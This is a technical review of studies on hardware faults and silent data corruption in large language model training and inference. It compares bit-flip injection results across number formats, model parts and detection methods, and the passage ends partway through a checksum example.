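LLMFT hardly helped against the sparse faults. Llama's perplexity still rose by 3.86, and the detector added 13.5% to the running time. But Xia and colleagues didn't retrain the detector and connected it to these models through their own adapter, so the comparison is weak evidence of how well it works in the setting it was designed for.

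### Does training absorb hardware noise?

Many engineers expect training to tolerate occasional hardware errors. Tyagi and colleagues explain that training is already random, clipping limits large gradients, and billions of correct updates can dilute a single wrong update.

The 2023 experiments suggest that training can recover from most one-off faults. The runs that ended slightly below fault-free accuracy mostly had a fault late in training, which left little time to recover. With 10% more training, they came within 2% of fault-free accuracy, and with 17% more, they came within 0.5%.

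The faulty network was slightly more accurate than the fault-free one in 65.5% to 86.3% of all runs. He suggests that the errors acted like the random noise engineers sometimes add to improve training. Chance is at least as plausible an explanation. If the fault-free run used for comparison happened to end with slightly below average accuracy, most other runs would beat it, with or without a fault.

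The sparse faults in *TrainSDC* also did limited damage considering how many there were. About 8,000 corrupted values raised perplexity by roughly 2%, though training had not fully corrected the damage by the end of the run.

The argument fails for errors large enough to dominate a running average, because correct updates then have almost no effect until the average recovers. It also fails for infinities and NaNs. *ATTNChecker* (2025) reports that injecting these values into a language model's attention calculations can make further training impossible, forcing engineers to return to a saved copy. A model that tolerates one-off faults may also not tolerate recurring ones. Pei and colleagues found that recurring faults on real faulty machines did more harm when training was already unstable.

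## Training on a chip that keeps making errors

A chip with a lasting defect can corrupt one training step after another, which leaves the correct steps little time to repair the damage. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* reports experiments in which researchers trained language models on real chips with such defects. A cloud provider lent them 15 *nodes* (servers with several accelerator chips each) that had failed its tests because they silently produced wrong results. Some had passed the tests at first and failed only after customers had used them for training.

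### Faulty servers paired with healthy ones

Each faulty node trained the same model as a healthy partner, on the same data and at the same time. The compiler fixed the order of all operations, so any two healthy nodes produced exactly the same numbers. Any difference between a faulty node's numbers and its partner's was therefore caused by the faulty hardware.

Errors accumulate during training, and after a few steps nobody can tell a new error from the effects of an old one. The researchers therefore copied correct values from the healthy node at different points. To measure the errors in a single attention or feed-forward block, they compared the two nodes' outputs after each block and overwrote the faulty ones. To measure the errors in a whole step, they compared the gradients and then overwrote only the updated weights. In a third experiment, they let the faulty nodes run uncorrected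 for 2,500 steps. The model used the Llama 3 8B architecture and BF16 precision, with half the usual layers in the first experiment.

Three of the 15 nodes made no errors in the block experiment. On Node 11, the worst, 2.9% of the values from the attention blocks in the forward pass were wrong, compared with about two in a billion on Node 6. The errors often came in bursts, separated by long stretches without any. In Node 9's worst step, the wrong attention values in the forward pass were off by an average of 119 times the correct value.

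The error in the gradients was smaller over a whole training step. It never exceeded 5.1% of the gradients' correct overall size on Node 11, or 3.7% on any other node.

The measurements may understate the errors, because these defects appear mainly under load, and copying values between nodes leaves the chips idle part of the time. Node 14 rarely made an error when the nodes exchanged values after every block, but its gradients were wrong in every step when the nodes exchanged values only once per step.

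### Drifting weights and two ruined models

In the uncorrected runs, the loss on every faulty node matched that of the healthy node, but the faulty nodes' weights drifted steadily away from the healthy node's. Node 13 made no errors for the first 450 steps, then its weights quickly began to drift. Most nodes drifted at a similar rate, although some made errors millions of times as often as others. The researchers conclude that an error only pushes training onto a different path, and that the shape of the loss surface determines how fast the paths separate. If so, drift alone doesn't indicate a worse model, since changing the order of the training data also changes the weights.

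The researchers then fine-tuned the language model Mistral-7B on six question-answering tasks. Of the 90 runs on faulty nodes, 88 ended with roughly normal accuracy. The other two, both on Node 6, ended with 0% accuracy. Guessing would have done better, so these models had presumably stopped giving valid answers. In one of the two runs, the loss had jumped near the end of training. Similar jumps on Nodes 4 and 7 came earlier, and training recovered.

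Node 6 had seemed one of the milder cases, with gradient errors of at most 0.4%. Node 11 made far more errors but finished all six tasks normally. A node's average error rate is therefore a poor predictor of the risk of a ruined run.

For comparison, the researchers trained on a healthy node with the data in a different order. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* reports that the faulty nodes changed no more answers than this reordering did. Apart from the two ruined models, that is true for five tasks in its full results, but not for ScienceQA. There the reordering changed 14.6% of the answers, and six faulty nodes changed more, up to 21.5%. With only one reordering per task, it is hard to say whether this difference is due to the faults or to chance.

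Checksums on the matrix multiplications, like those in ReaLM, detected errors frequently only on Node 14. The allowance for rounding may have hidden small errors, or computing the checksums may have reduced the load and so caused fewer errors. The errors may also have occurred outside the matrix multiplications. These tests used FP32. In BF16, which has far larger rounding errors, the same check raised false alarms on healthy nodes.

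### Replaying faults from a simulated H100

Researchers can see what defects do by studying real faulty nodes, but they can't choose the defect or how often it acts. Tyagi and colleagues controlled both by using an RTL simulation of NVIDIA's H100 GPU, in which they fixed single points in the arithmetic units, registers and caches at 0 or 1. They injected more faults into units that take up more of the chip, and ran the simulated units on calculations recorded from real training.

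This produced more than 6,000 *error signatures*, each recording which values and bits a fault changes and by how much. The training experiments used only errors that the chip's own protection had missed. The sketch shows three typical patterns in an output matrix, where x marks a wrong value and X a very wrong one.

```
 tensor core       arithmetic unit     cache line

 . . . . . .       . . . . . .         . . . . . .
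 . x x x . .       . . . . X .         x x x x x x
 . x x x . .       . . . . . .         . . . . . .
 . x x x . .       . X . . . .         . . . . . .
 . . . . . .       . . . . . .         . . . . . .
```

A fault in a tensor core, the GPU's unit for matrix multiplication, caused 3-by-3 patches of wrong values, all with the same bit flipped. A stuck output bit in an ordinary arithmetic unit left most results correct but caused occasional large errors. A fault in a cache line corrupted a whole row, often in the high-order bits.

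Tyagi and colleagues replayed such errors while training two versions of the language model GPT-2, Small (124 million weights) and Medium (355 million), from scratch on 16 H100s. In each run, one GPU had a defect that became active at a set step and then acted in each later step with probability r (at r = 0.001, about once in 1,000 steps). Each time the defect acted, the software picked a layer and one type of result (a forward output, an activation gradient or a weight gradient) and corrupted a small block of values in that result.

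The replay gives single-bit flips extra weight, but a study by Tung and colleagues, partly the same team, found that most flips in GPU logic involve several bits. It also found that about half of all corrupted values were set to 0. It is hard to predict how a more realistic mix of errors would change the results. A single zero does little harm, but a fault in the control logic often corrupted 20% to 75% of the output from one of the GPU's processing blocks, mostly by setting values to 0.

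### Four ways for a run to go wrong

Over 7,664 runs, Tyagi and colleagues observed four failure modes.

| Failure mode | Training loss | NaNs in the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Spike and recover | jumps, then returns to normal | occasional |
| Spike and degrade | rises and stays high | frequent |
| Silent degradation | settles above normal | none |
| Gradual drift | looks normal, but the weights are wrong | none |

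The first two depend on a standard safeguard, the *NaN check*. If the loss is infinite or NaN, the program skips the weight update and halves the *loss scale*, a factor that keeps small gradients from being rounded to zero. Training loses only a few steps if this happens rarely, but if it happens often, the program skips many updates and the loss scale becomes very small, so the model almost stops learning.

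In silent degradation, the wrong values stay finite but are large enough to make the model worse. Gradual drift comes mainly from faults in the backward pass that add a small error to many updates.

One-off faults in the study by He also caused lasting losses of accuracy without any error message, so Tyagi and colleagues overstate when they claim that studies of such faults would show only the first mode.

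### How many runs survived

Between 57% and 76% of the runs, depending on the model and number format, ended within 1% of the normal perplexity of 28.54. These shares depend on how many runs had a rarely active defect, so they are not the odds that training on a real defective GPU would end this close to normal. Fault rates from 0.001 to 0.01 had no measurable effect on perplexity, and harm appeared only at 0.05 and above.

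Even a constant fault often did little damage, but some runs were badly affected, which the median alone does not show. In FP16 with a fault in every step, the median perplexity was 28.58, but the 95th percentile was 192.4, nearly seven times the normal value.

Faults that began at step 2,571 led to a wider range of outcomes than faults that began at step 5,142 or 7,713. Tyagi and colleagues attribute this to models being more sensitive early in training. But a defect that starts earlier is also active for more steps. The even spacing of the starting points suggests runs of about 10,300 steps, so the earliest defects would have been active for three-quarters of the run and the latest for a quarter.

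The type of corrupted result mattered more than whether the NaN check was on. Faults in forward outputs and activation gradients led to crash rates of around 60%, while training mostly corrected faults in weight gradients. Tyagi and colleagues attribute the difference partly to averaging weight gradients across GPUs. However, a wrong activation also reaches the shared weights only through those averaged gradients. A better explanation may be that, as with one-off faults, a wrong activation can distort the gradients of many weights instead of just one.

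Some GPT-2 Medium models with almost normal perplexity also did worse than fault-free models on two language tests. A small difference would be weak evidence of hidden damage, because reordering the data changed accuracy by up to 3.7 percentage points in the fine-tuning experiments on healthy hardware.

### Is FP8 the most resilient format?

Tyagi and colleagues rank FP8 as the most resilient format, followed by BF16 and then FP16, because final perplexity varied least in FP8. The table gives the outcomes for GPT-2 Small. The last column is what remains after subtracting the other two.

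| Format | Crashed | Finished, perplexity off by more than 1% | Finished, perplexity normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP16 | 16.7% | 11.0% | 72.3% |
| BF16 | 26.9% | 6.3% | 66.8% |
| FP8 | 41.9% | 0.5% | 57.6% |

The ranking by final perplexity includes only runs that didn't crash, since a crashed run has no final perplexity. Ranking by the share of runs that produced a normal model exactly reverses the order.

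FP8 does have an advantage for engineers who worry most about hidden damage. Among the runs that finished, less than 1% were degraded in FP8, compared with about 9% in BF16 and 13% in FP16. Engineers notice a crash and can return to a saved copy, but they might put a degraded model into use without knowing it.

Tyagi and colleagues attribute the higher crash rates of BF16 and FP8 to a narrower range of values, which makes overflow more likely. This could be true of FP8, whose E4M3 version has a maximum of 448, but it can't be true of BF16, whose maximum of 3.4 × 10³⁸ is far higher than FP16's 65,504.

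BF16's wide range is a more likely cause of its extra crashes. Flipping the top exponent bit enlarges a small number far more in BF16 than in FP16, and the next multiplication can then easily overflow. The exponent also takes up a larger share of the bits in BF16 and E4M3 than in FP16, so a random flip hits it more often. The study didn't test either explanation, and its results for training may not hold for a trained model in use.

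### Bit position, kernel and training stage

*Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* examines intermittent faults more closely, on a single GPU. The researchers flipped one bit in an input to the GPU's matrix-multiplication instructions and restored it afterwards, so only the calculation was wrong. Most tests used a Llama-type model with 60 million weights, trained in BF16 for 1,000 steps with faults in about one step in ten.

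Flips in the sign and mantissa bits had no noticeable effect on the loss. Flips in the two exponent bits that can multiply a number by 256 or 65,536 raised the loss, and flips in the three exponent bits above them produced NaNs.

The researchers then injected faults into one kernel at a time. The model used five matrix multiplication kernels in the forward pass and ten in the backward pass. Faults in the backward pass caused almost every measurable increase in the loss. The overall size of the gradients stayed at its normal level of about 2 after forward faults but rose to between 100 and 10¹⁹ after some backward faults. The most striking effect in the forward pass was in the kernel that appears to compute the attention scores, where the scores reached 3 × 10²⁰. Scores that large can make the model draw on only one token, but the effect was temporary.

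This seems to contradict Tyagi and colleagues, who found that faults in forward outputs were among the most harmful. The results differ partly because the studies count different things. Flips in the top exponent bit produced NaNs in almost every kernel, including the forward ones, and a NaN can crash a run without first raising its measured loss. The replayed H100 errors could also corrupt whole rows of finished outputs, while these flips affected only one of the GPU's many parallel lanes.

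To test the effect of the fault rate, the researchers flipped the second-highest exponent bit in one sensitive kernel.

| Faulty steps | Loss | Perplexity (calculated from the loss) |
|---|---|---|
| none | 4.30 | 74 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4.30 | 74 |
| 1 in 100 | 4.33 | 76 |
| 1 in 10 | 4.77 | 118 |
| every step | 7.38 | 1,600 |

At a fault rate of 1 in 100, perplexity was about 3% higher. That would count as a changed outcome under Tyagi and colleagues' 1% limit, although they found that rate harmless. No single fault rate is safe for every defect, because a fault that always hits a high exponent bit in a sensitive calculation does more harm than a typical one.

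### Errors that a NaN check misses

NaNs and infinities arise when a calculation overflows or has no valid result. Checking for them doesn't detect gradual drift, because each wrong gradient is an ordinary number. The weights move slightly in the wrong direction, while the loss remains finite and looks normal. In Tung and colleagues' simulations, only 1.01% of some 600 million corrupted values were NaN or infinite. Some of the others might have become NaN in later calculations, so the check can catch more than 1% of harmful errors, but only if they grow large enough.

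The check is still worth having. In FP16 at fault rates of 0.05 and above, Tyagi and colleagues found that most harmful faults ended in a crash without the check, but with it the most common outcome was a spike followed by recovery. But the FP16 runs that finished had perplexities up to about 600% above normal, and some extreme cases remained even with the check on.

The single-GPU study found that gradient clipping can hide another failure. Clipping multiplies all gradients by the permitted size divided by their actual size. If the actual size is infinite, the factor is 0, which discards the gradients from that step. The optimizer then updates the weights using only its running average of earlier gradients. On a cluster, one faulty GPU could thus waste the work of all the others without producing a NaN.

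This can happen only if the individual gradients are still finite, because infinity times 0 is NaN. The program measures their overall size by adding up their squares, and in FP32 a square overflows to infinity once a gradient exceeds about 1.8 × 10¹⁹. That fits the experiment, in which the largest finite size was around 10¹⁹ and the next step up was infinity.

Watching the loss isn't enough either. Xia and colleagues found that faults in queries and keys hardly changed the loss at first but left lasting damage. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* proposes monitoring how far the weights move in each step. If this distance changes abruptly, the program repeats the step. The researchers tested the method over 10,000 steps, with a fault lasting one to five steps about every 100 steps.

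| Model size | Loss without faults | With faults | With faults and repeated steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 million weights | 3.50 | 3.61 | 3.50 |
| 350 million | 3.25 | 3.37 | 3.25 |
| 1.3 billion | 3.26 | 3.34 | 3.26 |

Without protection, the faults set training back by the equivalent of 3,000 to 4,000 normal steps. Monitoring added about 1% to the running time. But the researchers switched the fault off while the program repeated a step. On a chip with a lasting defect, the same calculation could go wrong again, so repeating the step on another chip would be safer. The test also used flips chosen for their strong effect, so it doesn't show that the method can detect gradual drift.

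### From small models to large ones

It is unclear from these experiments whether larger models are more vulnerable. In FP16, the share of degraded runs rose from 11.0% for GPT-2 Small to 13.8% for Medium. Tyagi and colleagues suggest that larger models give faults more opportunities to do hidden damage, but two sizes are too few to establish a trend. In the single-GPU study, faults raised the loss by 0.11, 0.12 and 0.08 from the smallest model to the largest, but the largest had a different mix of flipped bits.

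The arithmetic should apply to models of any size. An exponent flip enlarges a small gradient by the same factor in a large model as in a small one, and clipping still discards the step when the gradient's size is infinite. The percentages and the harmless fault rates are much less likely to apply to models of other sizes.

One reason is the number of GPUs. Averaging over 1,000 copies of a model instead of 16 would shrink a finite error in one copy by a factor of about 60, but would not remove a NaN. A large cluster is also likely to have more than one defective chip. At Meta's estimate of one fault per thousand devices, the 16,000 GPUs that trained the largest Llama 3 model would include about 16 defective ones, whereas Tyagi and colleagues assume one per run.

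Training length also matters. The experiments on real faulty nodes are the closest to production in model size, but their pretraining runs lasted only 2,500 steps and had no loss spikes. The researchers acknowledge that spikes occur in longer pretraining runs, and that their own runs may have been too short, or their model too small, to show them.

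## Random bit flips in large language model inference

A language model doesn't update its weights during inference, so it can't gradually correct a corrupted weight as training can. It also generates each token from the ones before it, so one wrong token can change the rest of the answer.

### How a fault spreads through an answer

Language models work on *tokens*, which are words or parts of words. *Inference*, the use of a trained model to answer a request, begins with *prefill*, in which the model processes all the tokens of the prompt together. Each attention layer computes a key and a value for every token and stores them in the *key-value cache* in GPU memory. The model then generates the answer one token at a time, a process called *decoding*. In each step, it processes only the newest token, reads the keys and values of the earlier tokens from the cache, and scores every possible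 next token.

In *Demystifying the Resilience of Large Language Model Inference*, Sun, Coalson and colleagues (2025) traced the effects of a wrong weight and a wrong activation through a model. The sketch shows the typical pattern, with one row per token and an x marking each wrong value.

```
                   wrong weight     wrong activation

 output of the      . . x . .        . . . . .
 faulty layer       . . x . .        . . x . .
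                    . . x . .        . . . . .

 output of the      x x x x x        . . . . .
 next layer         x x x x x        x x x x x
                    x x x x x        . . . . .
```

When a bit flips in a stored weight, the model uses the wrong value for every token, so the error appears in a whole column of the layer's output and then spreads to every value in the next layer. During decoding, the output has only one row at a time, but the error recurs with each new token until the program reloads the weight.

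A wrong activation directly affects one token in one pass through the model, and in the traced example the next normalization layer removed most of the error. The fault can still affect later tokens if it leaves a wrong key or value in the cache or makes the model choose a different token, which then becomes the input for the next step.

### The 2023 study and its "quite resilient" models

In 2023, Agarwal and colleagues published *Resilience Assessment of Large Language Models under Transient Hardware Faults*, one of the first fault injection studies of language models. They tested five models, including versions of BERT, GPT-2 and T5, and found them "quite resilient to transient faults overall". According to a summary by the blogger monkemanx (2026), they used LLTFI to flip single bits in the results of floating-point instructions on a CPU. In more than 210,000 injections, an average of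 0.9% of the flips changed the output. They left out faults in stored weights because they assumed ECC protects the memory.

A fault can change a model's output without making it wrong. UBC's project web page, *Resilience Assessment of ML Models under Hardware Faults*, gives an example in which T5 translates a sentence about "the House" into French. One fault replaced the word for "assembly" with the word for "parliament", which kept the meaning. Another produced an unrelated phrase about someone having had the chance to speak.

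Sun and colleagues object that the 2023 study tested models with at most 223 million weights, used only ten inputs per dataset, and relied on automatic text comparisons that may not capture meaning. They set out to repeat the test on larger models and to inject faults into weights as well.

### Thirteen million injections

The 2025 study tested three general models, Llama3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Falcon3-7B, and several specialized ones. The models answered multiple-choice questions, solved school mathematics problems from the GSM8K dataset, translated, summarized, and answered questions about a text. In each run, the researchers introduced one fault by flipping either one or two bits in an activation (a computation fault) or two bits in a weight (a memory fault). In tasks that require longer answers, the computation fault occurred in one randomly chosen generation step.

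The experiments injected over 13 million faults in about 4,800 GPU hours. The number of different faults is probably much smaller, because a fixed random seed repeated the same set of fault positions.

Sun and colleagues flipped two bits per weight because ECC corrects single flips. Their results, like those for double flips in the driving studies, apply mainly to memory without ECC.

On average, the faults lowered a model's score by 2.28%, and the largest loss was 13.09%. These are relative changes, so a 2.28% loss turns a score of 80 into about 78.2. Since every run had a fault, the figures measure how harmful a fault is, but not how often one occurs.

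The largest loss occurred in Qwen2.5-7B on GSM8K with memory faults. It was close to 12.5%, which is the chance that two random flips in a 16-bit weight include the top exponent bit. The model's weights are in BF16, so flips in that bit probably caused most of the loss.

Multiple-choice scores fell by an average of 1.65%, and scores on tasks with longer answers fell by 3.2%. Sun and colleagues explain that a model can still pick the right option if a fault changes the options' scores only slightly, whereas a wrong token in a longer answer affects the tokens after it. In one GSM8K example, a fault changed a plus sign to a minus sign in the second step of a solution, and the final answer was wrong.

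Faults of this kind were rare, though. The average loss on GSM8K was 3.85%, the highest of any task, but nearly all of it came from memory faults, which lowered scores by 13.09% for Qwen and 9.36% for Falcon. If the average counts both models and all three fault types equally, computation faults lowered the score by about 0.2%. The study's claim that language models "are not truly resilient" is therefore based mainly on faults in weights, which Agarwal and colleagues did not test. The two studies largely agree on computation faults.

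### When a fault improves the score

For multiple-choice and mathematics questions, Sun and colleagues call a fault masked if the model's answer is correct and a silent data corruption (SDC) if it is wrong. Most injection studies instead compare the model's answer with its answer in the golden (fault-free) run.

Suppose a model normally answers 60 of 100 questions correctly. A fault makes three of its right answers wrong and four of its wrong answers right, so its score rises to 61. A comparison with the golden run would find seven changed answers. Under the 2025 definition, all 39 wrong answers are SDCs, although the model would have got 36 of them wrong without the fault.

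A fault changes a score by the number of answers it corrects minus the number it spoils. Computation faults could therefore raise scores on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, by correcting more answers than they spoil. Many answers can also change while the score stays the same.

The definition also affects the study's finding that most SDCs on GSM8K were subtly wrong rather than obviously distorted. Some of the subtly wrong answers must be the model's ordinary mistakes. That would explain why they occurred after single flips in every bit position, even the lowest, where a flip hardly changes the number.

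Distorted answers, which contain repeated or meaningless tokens, are better evidence of damage. They made up 13.28% of the answers after memory faults but only 0.89% to 1.21% after computation faults. All of them came from flips in the sign or exponent bits, mostly the top exponent bit. The percentages appear to be for Qwen2.5-7B.

### Written reasoning and beam search

*Chain-of-thought* prompting makes a model write out intermediate steps before it answers. With this method, computation faults during the reasoning hardly changed the GSM8K scores of Qwen and Falcon. Memory faults reduced the scores by roughly 10%, and by more when the models had to answer directly. Sun and colleagues conclude that a model can sometimes recover from a wrong token in its reasoning, but not from one in its final answer.

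The comparison between chain-of-thought and direct answers assumes one fault per answer, regardless of length. Generating 200 tokens of reasoning takes far longer than generating a two-token answer, so a transient fault is much more likely to occur in that time. Chain-of-thought makes each computation fault less harmful, but it may not reduce the number of wrong answers per hour of operation.

The method for choosing tokens also affects resilience. *Greedy search* always takes the token with the highest score. *Beam search* keeps several partial answers and continues those with the highest combined probability, so it can drop one that contains an unlikely token. In tests with two-bit computation faults, beam search made a translation model and a summarization model more resilient than greedy search did, but the difference was not statistically significant for the general models. Keeping two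 partial answers gave most of the benefit, and keeping more mainly took longer.

### Faults in prefill, the first token and later tokens

*Not All Errors Are Equal* examines when a fault does harm. It uses LLMFI to inject single bit flips into three FP16 models, Phi-3.5-mini, DeepSeek-7B and Gemma-7B, on 13 tasks. LLMFI splits inference into three stages. In prefill, the model fills the cache. In the first-token stage, it processes the last token of the prompt again to choose the first token of the answer. In decoding, it generates the rest of the answer.

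The table shows the average loss for the three models in percentage points. ARC consists of multiple-choice science questions, BoolQ of yes-or-no questions, and HumanEval of programming tasks.

| Task | Fault in | Prefill | First token | Decoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | activation | 0.58 | 2.90 | 0.09 |
| ARC | weight | 1.38 | 0.49 | 0.00 |
| BoolQ | activation | 0.90 | 4.25 | 0.00 |
| BoolQ | weight | 1.67 | 0.59 | 0.00 |
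| GSM8K | activation | 0.83 | 1.25 | 0.75 |
| GSM8K | weight | 1.93 | 2.20 | 0.99 |
| HumanEval | activation | 2.26 | 3.95 | 0.44 |
| HumanEval | weight | 4.21 | 5.01 | 0.58 |

The largest average losses were 4.25 points for multiple-choice answers and 5.01 points for longer answers. Some models lost slightly more, with Phi losing 4.65 points on BoolQ and Gemma losing 5.31 on HumanEval.

In multiple-choice tasks, the first generated token is the answer, so faults after it make almost no difference. An activation fault does more harm in the first-token stage, where it directly affects the answer, than in prefill, where it usually affects only one of many prompt tokens. A weight fault does more harm in prefill because it distorts the cached keys and values of the whole prompt. In the first-token stage, it affects only one token before the model answers.

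In longer answers, a weight fault in the first-token stage does more harm because the wrong weight also affects every later token.

The measured losses from decoding faults are probably underestimates for programming tasks. LLMFI picks a random step among up to 512, and many answers are shorter, so some faults occur after the useful part of the answer. Some steps are also much more sensitive to faults than others. In one GSM8K problem, the researchers injected 100 faults at every fourth step from the 4th to the 64th. Faults at most steps led to almost no wrong answers, but at two steps up to 10% of the answers were wrong. The researchers suggest that these steps produce important tokens, such as the numbers in a calculation.

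The first-token figures need a different correction because, in normal use, a model processes the last prompt token together with the rest of the prompt. In a 1,000-token prompt, that token accounts for only about a thousandth of the prefill work, so a random fault would rarely affect it.

### The down-projection and the top exponent bit

The harm a fault does also depends on where in the model it occurs. Phi has 32 *blocks*, each with an attention layer and a feed-forward layer. When activation faults occurred in the first-token stage, its accuracy on ARC was 81.26% to 82.21% for faults in the first 29 blocks and 80.16% to 80.39% for those in the last three. The other models had a similar drop in accuracy when faults occurred in their last three or four blocks. Errors in earlier blocks pass through more layers that can reduce them.

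The *down-projection*, the last matrix multiplication in a feed-forward layer, was much more sensitive. Faults in the last block's down-projection cut BoolQ accuracy by 7 to 10 points, to 76.78% for Phi, 72.13% for DeepSeek and 74.58% for Gemma. ReaLM had also found this multiplication to be sensitive.

*Not All Errors Are Equal* attributes this to the size of the matrices. The feed-forward layer expands each token's list of activations, which supposedly spreads an error out, and then the down-projection shortens the list, which concentrates it. But LLMFI injects activation faults into the output of a multiplication, after the down-projection has shortened the list. The rule behind FT2 is a better explanation. No activation function or scaling step reduces an error in the down-projection's output before that output is added to the activations that pass from block to block.

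FP16 numbers are most sensitive to flips in bit 14, the top exponent bit. Flipping this bit during prefill lowered Phi's accuracy on BoolQ from 84.00% to 62.79%, while flips in the other bits gave accuracies from 80.46% to 92.89%. A random flip is very unlikely to make a model 9 points more accurate, so this test probably used a small sample or an easier subset of questions. Flipping bit 14 clearly reduces accuracy, but the exact size of the drop is uncertain.

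The study also compared single and double flips in Phi's weights. Average accuracy over all tasks was 65.54% without faults, 63.97% with one flip and 61.92% with two. The study describes resilience to double flips as slightly lower. The second flip more than doubled the loss in accuracy, from 1.6 to 3.6 points, roughly as expected, since two flips are twice as likely to include bit 14.

*Not All Errors Are Equal* found that quantized integers were the most resilient format, followed by FP16, FP32 and BF16. Sun and colleagues also found FP16 the most resilient floating-point format and BF16 the least. FP32 and BF16 have the same number of exponent bits, but a random flip is twice as likely to hit the top exponent bit in BF16 because BF16 has half as many bits in total. Versions of Qwen2.5-7B with 4-bit and 8-bit weights kept almost 100% of their normal scores after two bit flips in a weight.

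Sun and colleagues tested Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights and found that model size had no clear effect on resilience to bit flips. But the largest model has about 21 times as many weights as the smallest, so it would have about 21 times as many faults at the same bit error rate.

### Crashes and silent errors in GPU instructions

Sun et al. and the LLMFI researchers changed only weights, activations and cached values, which rarely makes a program crash. *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors* uses NVBitFI to flip bits in the results of GPU instructions, including instructions that calculate memory addresses. It tests two sizes each of GPT2, Llama3.2 and Qwen3 on an A100 GPU.

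A single bit flip caused a crash or a wrong output in roughly 15% to 30% of runs, depending on the model, and most of these were crashes. Invalid memory accesses accounted for over 90% of the crashes. The calculations that take up most of a language model's running time, such as matrix multiplication, were fairly resilient, while less frequent integer instructions that often calculate addresses caused many crashes.

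The researchers also examined 200 silent errors in detail. Wrong numbers caused 178 of them, and wrong addresses caused the other 22. In one case, a wrong address made the program write a correct result to the wrong place in memory. The 200 errors apparently came from 3,000 flips in each of six models, which would be a rate of about 1.1%. That is close to the 0.9% reported for the 2023 study, although the hardware and many of the models differed.

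Flipping bit 30 of a 32-bit register, the top exponent bit of an FP32 number, caused silent errors far more often than flipping any other tested bit. The rate was as high as 24.2%, compared with less than 1% for the lowest bits. Crashes were spread much more evenly over the bits, since almost any wrong bit can make an address invalid. The study tested every fourth bit from 0 to 28, plus bits 30 and 31, so it skipped bit 14, which is also a top exponent bit when a register holds two FP16 numbers.

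The most vulnerable part of each model was the final layer, which turns the activations into scores for the next token. In Qwen3-0.6B, over 18% of the errors that reached this layer's output made the answer wrong, compared with roughly 3% to 6% for attention and feed-forward layers across the models. Sun and colleagues injected faults only inside the blocks, so they didn't test the final layer.

The studies disagree about which blocks are most sensitive. LLMFI's experiments suggest the last few are, while the instruction-level study found the highest error rate in the first block of Llama3.2-3B and scattered peaks in other models. monkemanx reports that the 2023 study found all layers about equally sensitive. LLMFI kept the position and bit of the fault fixed within each block, so its result may be specific to that choice. The instruction-level study spread 5,000 injections over all the blocks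 of a model, fewer than 180 per block in Llama3.2-3B, so its peaks could partly be due to chance. Engineers should therefore measure block sensitivity in their own model.

The studies also disagree about GSM8K, which was among the most resilient tasks in the instruction-level study, *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors*, whereas Sun and colleagues found it the most vulnerable. However, the instruction-level study used only one question or text from each dataset, because NVBitFI is slow, and its accuracy figure seems to count crashes as wrong answers. It also did not test faults in stored weights, which caused nearly all of the performance loss on GSM8K in Sun and colleagues' experiments.

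### Flips in the key-value cache

The instruction-level study assumed that no faults occur in the key-value cache. Researchers using LLMFI flipped bits in the cache, and ARC scores fell by only 0.23 points for DeepSeek and 0.78 for Phi. Faults in keys did about as much harm as faults in values. *Not All Errors Are Equal* concludes that the cache is generally more resilient than the weights.

A wrong value in the cache belongs to one token in one layer, so the model may give it little attention. It also disappears when the program discards the stored text, whereas a wrong weight affects every user.

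The average may hide large differences between layers. Phi's accuracy was 82.50% with cache faults in layer 8 but 73.33% in layer 9, compared with 85.20% without faults. If these figures are right, layer 9 alone accounts for nearly half of Phi's average loss over its 32 layers. The researchers suggest that some layers store more important context, but leave the question open.

The cache also grows with the length of the text. For each token, every layer of Phi stores a key and a value of 3,072 numbers each, which adds up to about 0.39 megabytes per token in FP16. At around 19,000 tokens, the cache takes up as much memory as the model's weights, so random flips would hit both equally often.

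### Why two studies disagree about mixture-of-experts models

A *mixture-of-experts* model replaces the feed-forward layer in a block with several alternatives, called experts. A small *router* selects a few of them for each token. A corrupted weight in an expert can't directly affect tokens that the router sends only to other experts, so one might expect these models to tolerate memory faults better than ordinary (*dense*) models.

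Sun and colleagues found this advantage in translation and question answering, but in multiple-choice tests their mixture-of-experts model did slightly worse than a dense one. They explain that the model processes the whole prompt at once, so some of its tokens will probably use the faulty expert. The error then spreads to the other tokens and changes which experts the router selects in later blocks. In longer answers, most of the later tokens don't use the faulty expert.

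*Not All Errors Are Equal* reports the opposite for multiple-choice questions. The table gives the loss in percentage points from a single bit flip in a weight.

| Task and stage | Phi, dense | Phi, mixture of experts |
|---|---|---|
| ARC, prefill | 1.38 | 0.66 |
| ARC, first token | 0.86 | 0.42 |
| BoolQ, prefill | 2.33 | 1.50 |
| BoolQ, first token | 0.89 | 0.79 |

For activation faults, neither type of model had a consistent advantage.

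The studies' different fault models may explain part of their disagreement. Sun and colleagues flipped two bits, apparently in BF16 weights, while the LLMFI researchers flipped one bit in an FP16 weight. A double flip is twice as likely to include the top exponent bit, and the resulting error is far larger in BF16. A larger error is more likely to spread from the affected tokens to all the others, which would cancel the advantage of having separate experts.

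The studies also used different models. Sun and colleagues compared Llama-3.2-3B with an 18.4-billion-weight model that an individual user had published on Hugging Face. The LLMFI researchers compared two models from one Microsoft series. The LLMFI comparison is probably more representative of commercial models, but one pair of models in each study is not enough to settle the question.

Both comparisons also use one fault per run. The larger Phi model has 41.9 billion weights and the dense one has 3.8 billion, so in the same type of unprotected memory, the larger model would have about 11 times as many flips. Even if each flip did half as much damage, the total damage would be over five times as great.

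Both studies found the router sensitive. When Sun and colleagues flipped two bits in router weights during translation, the choice of experts changed in 78.6% of the runs. The translation changed in 47.4% of those, or about 37% of all runs, but average translation quality fell by only about 2%. The researchers argue that routers need special protection. *Not All Errors Are Equal* points out that routers contain less than 0.1% of the weights, so such faults are rare. Protecting routers would also take little memory, since storing every router weight three times would make the model less than 0.2% larger.

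### Four software remedies

*Not All Errors Are Equal* proposes four remedies that need no new hardware. The most promising uses checksums only for the most sensitive matrix multiplications, the down-projection and the last multiplication in each attention layer. This recovered 80% to 90% of the accuracy lost to faults while checking only about 31% of the matrix work. The saving is an estimate based on the number of operations, so the running time could differ.

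These checksums work like ReaLM's, and they don't detect a wrong weight in memory. In this example, A holds the activations and W the weights, and a flip has changed the first weight from 1 to 17:

```
     A          W           Y
   1   2     17*  0      21*  2
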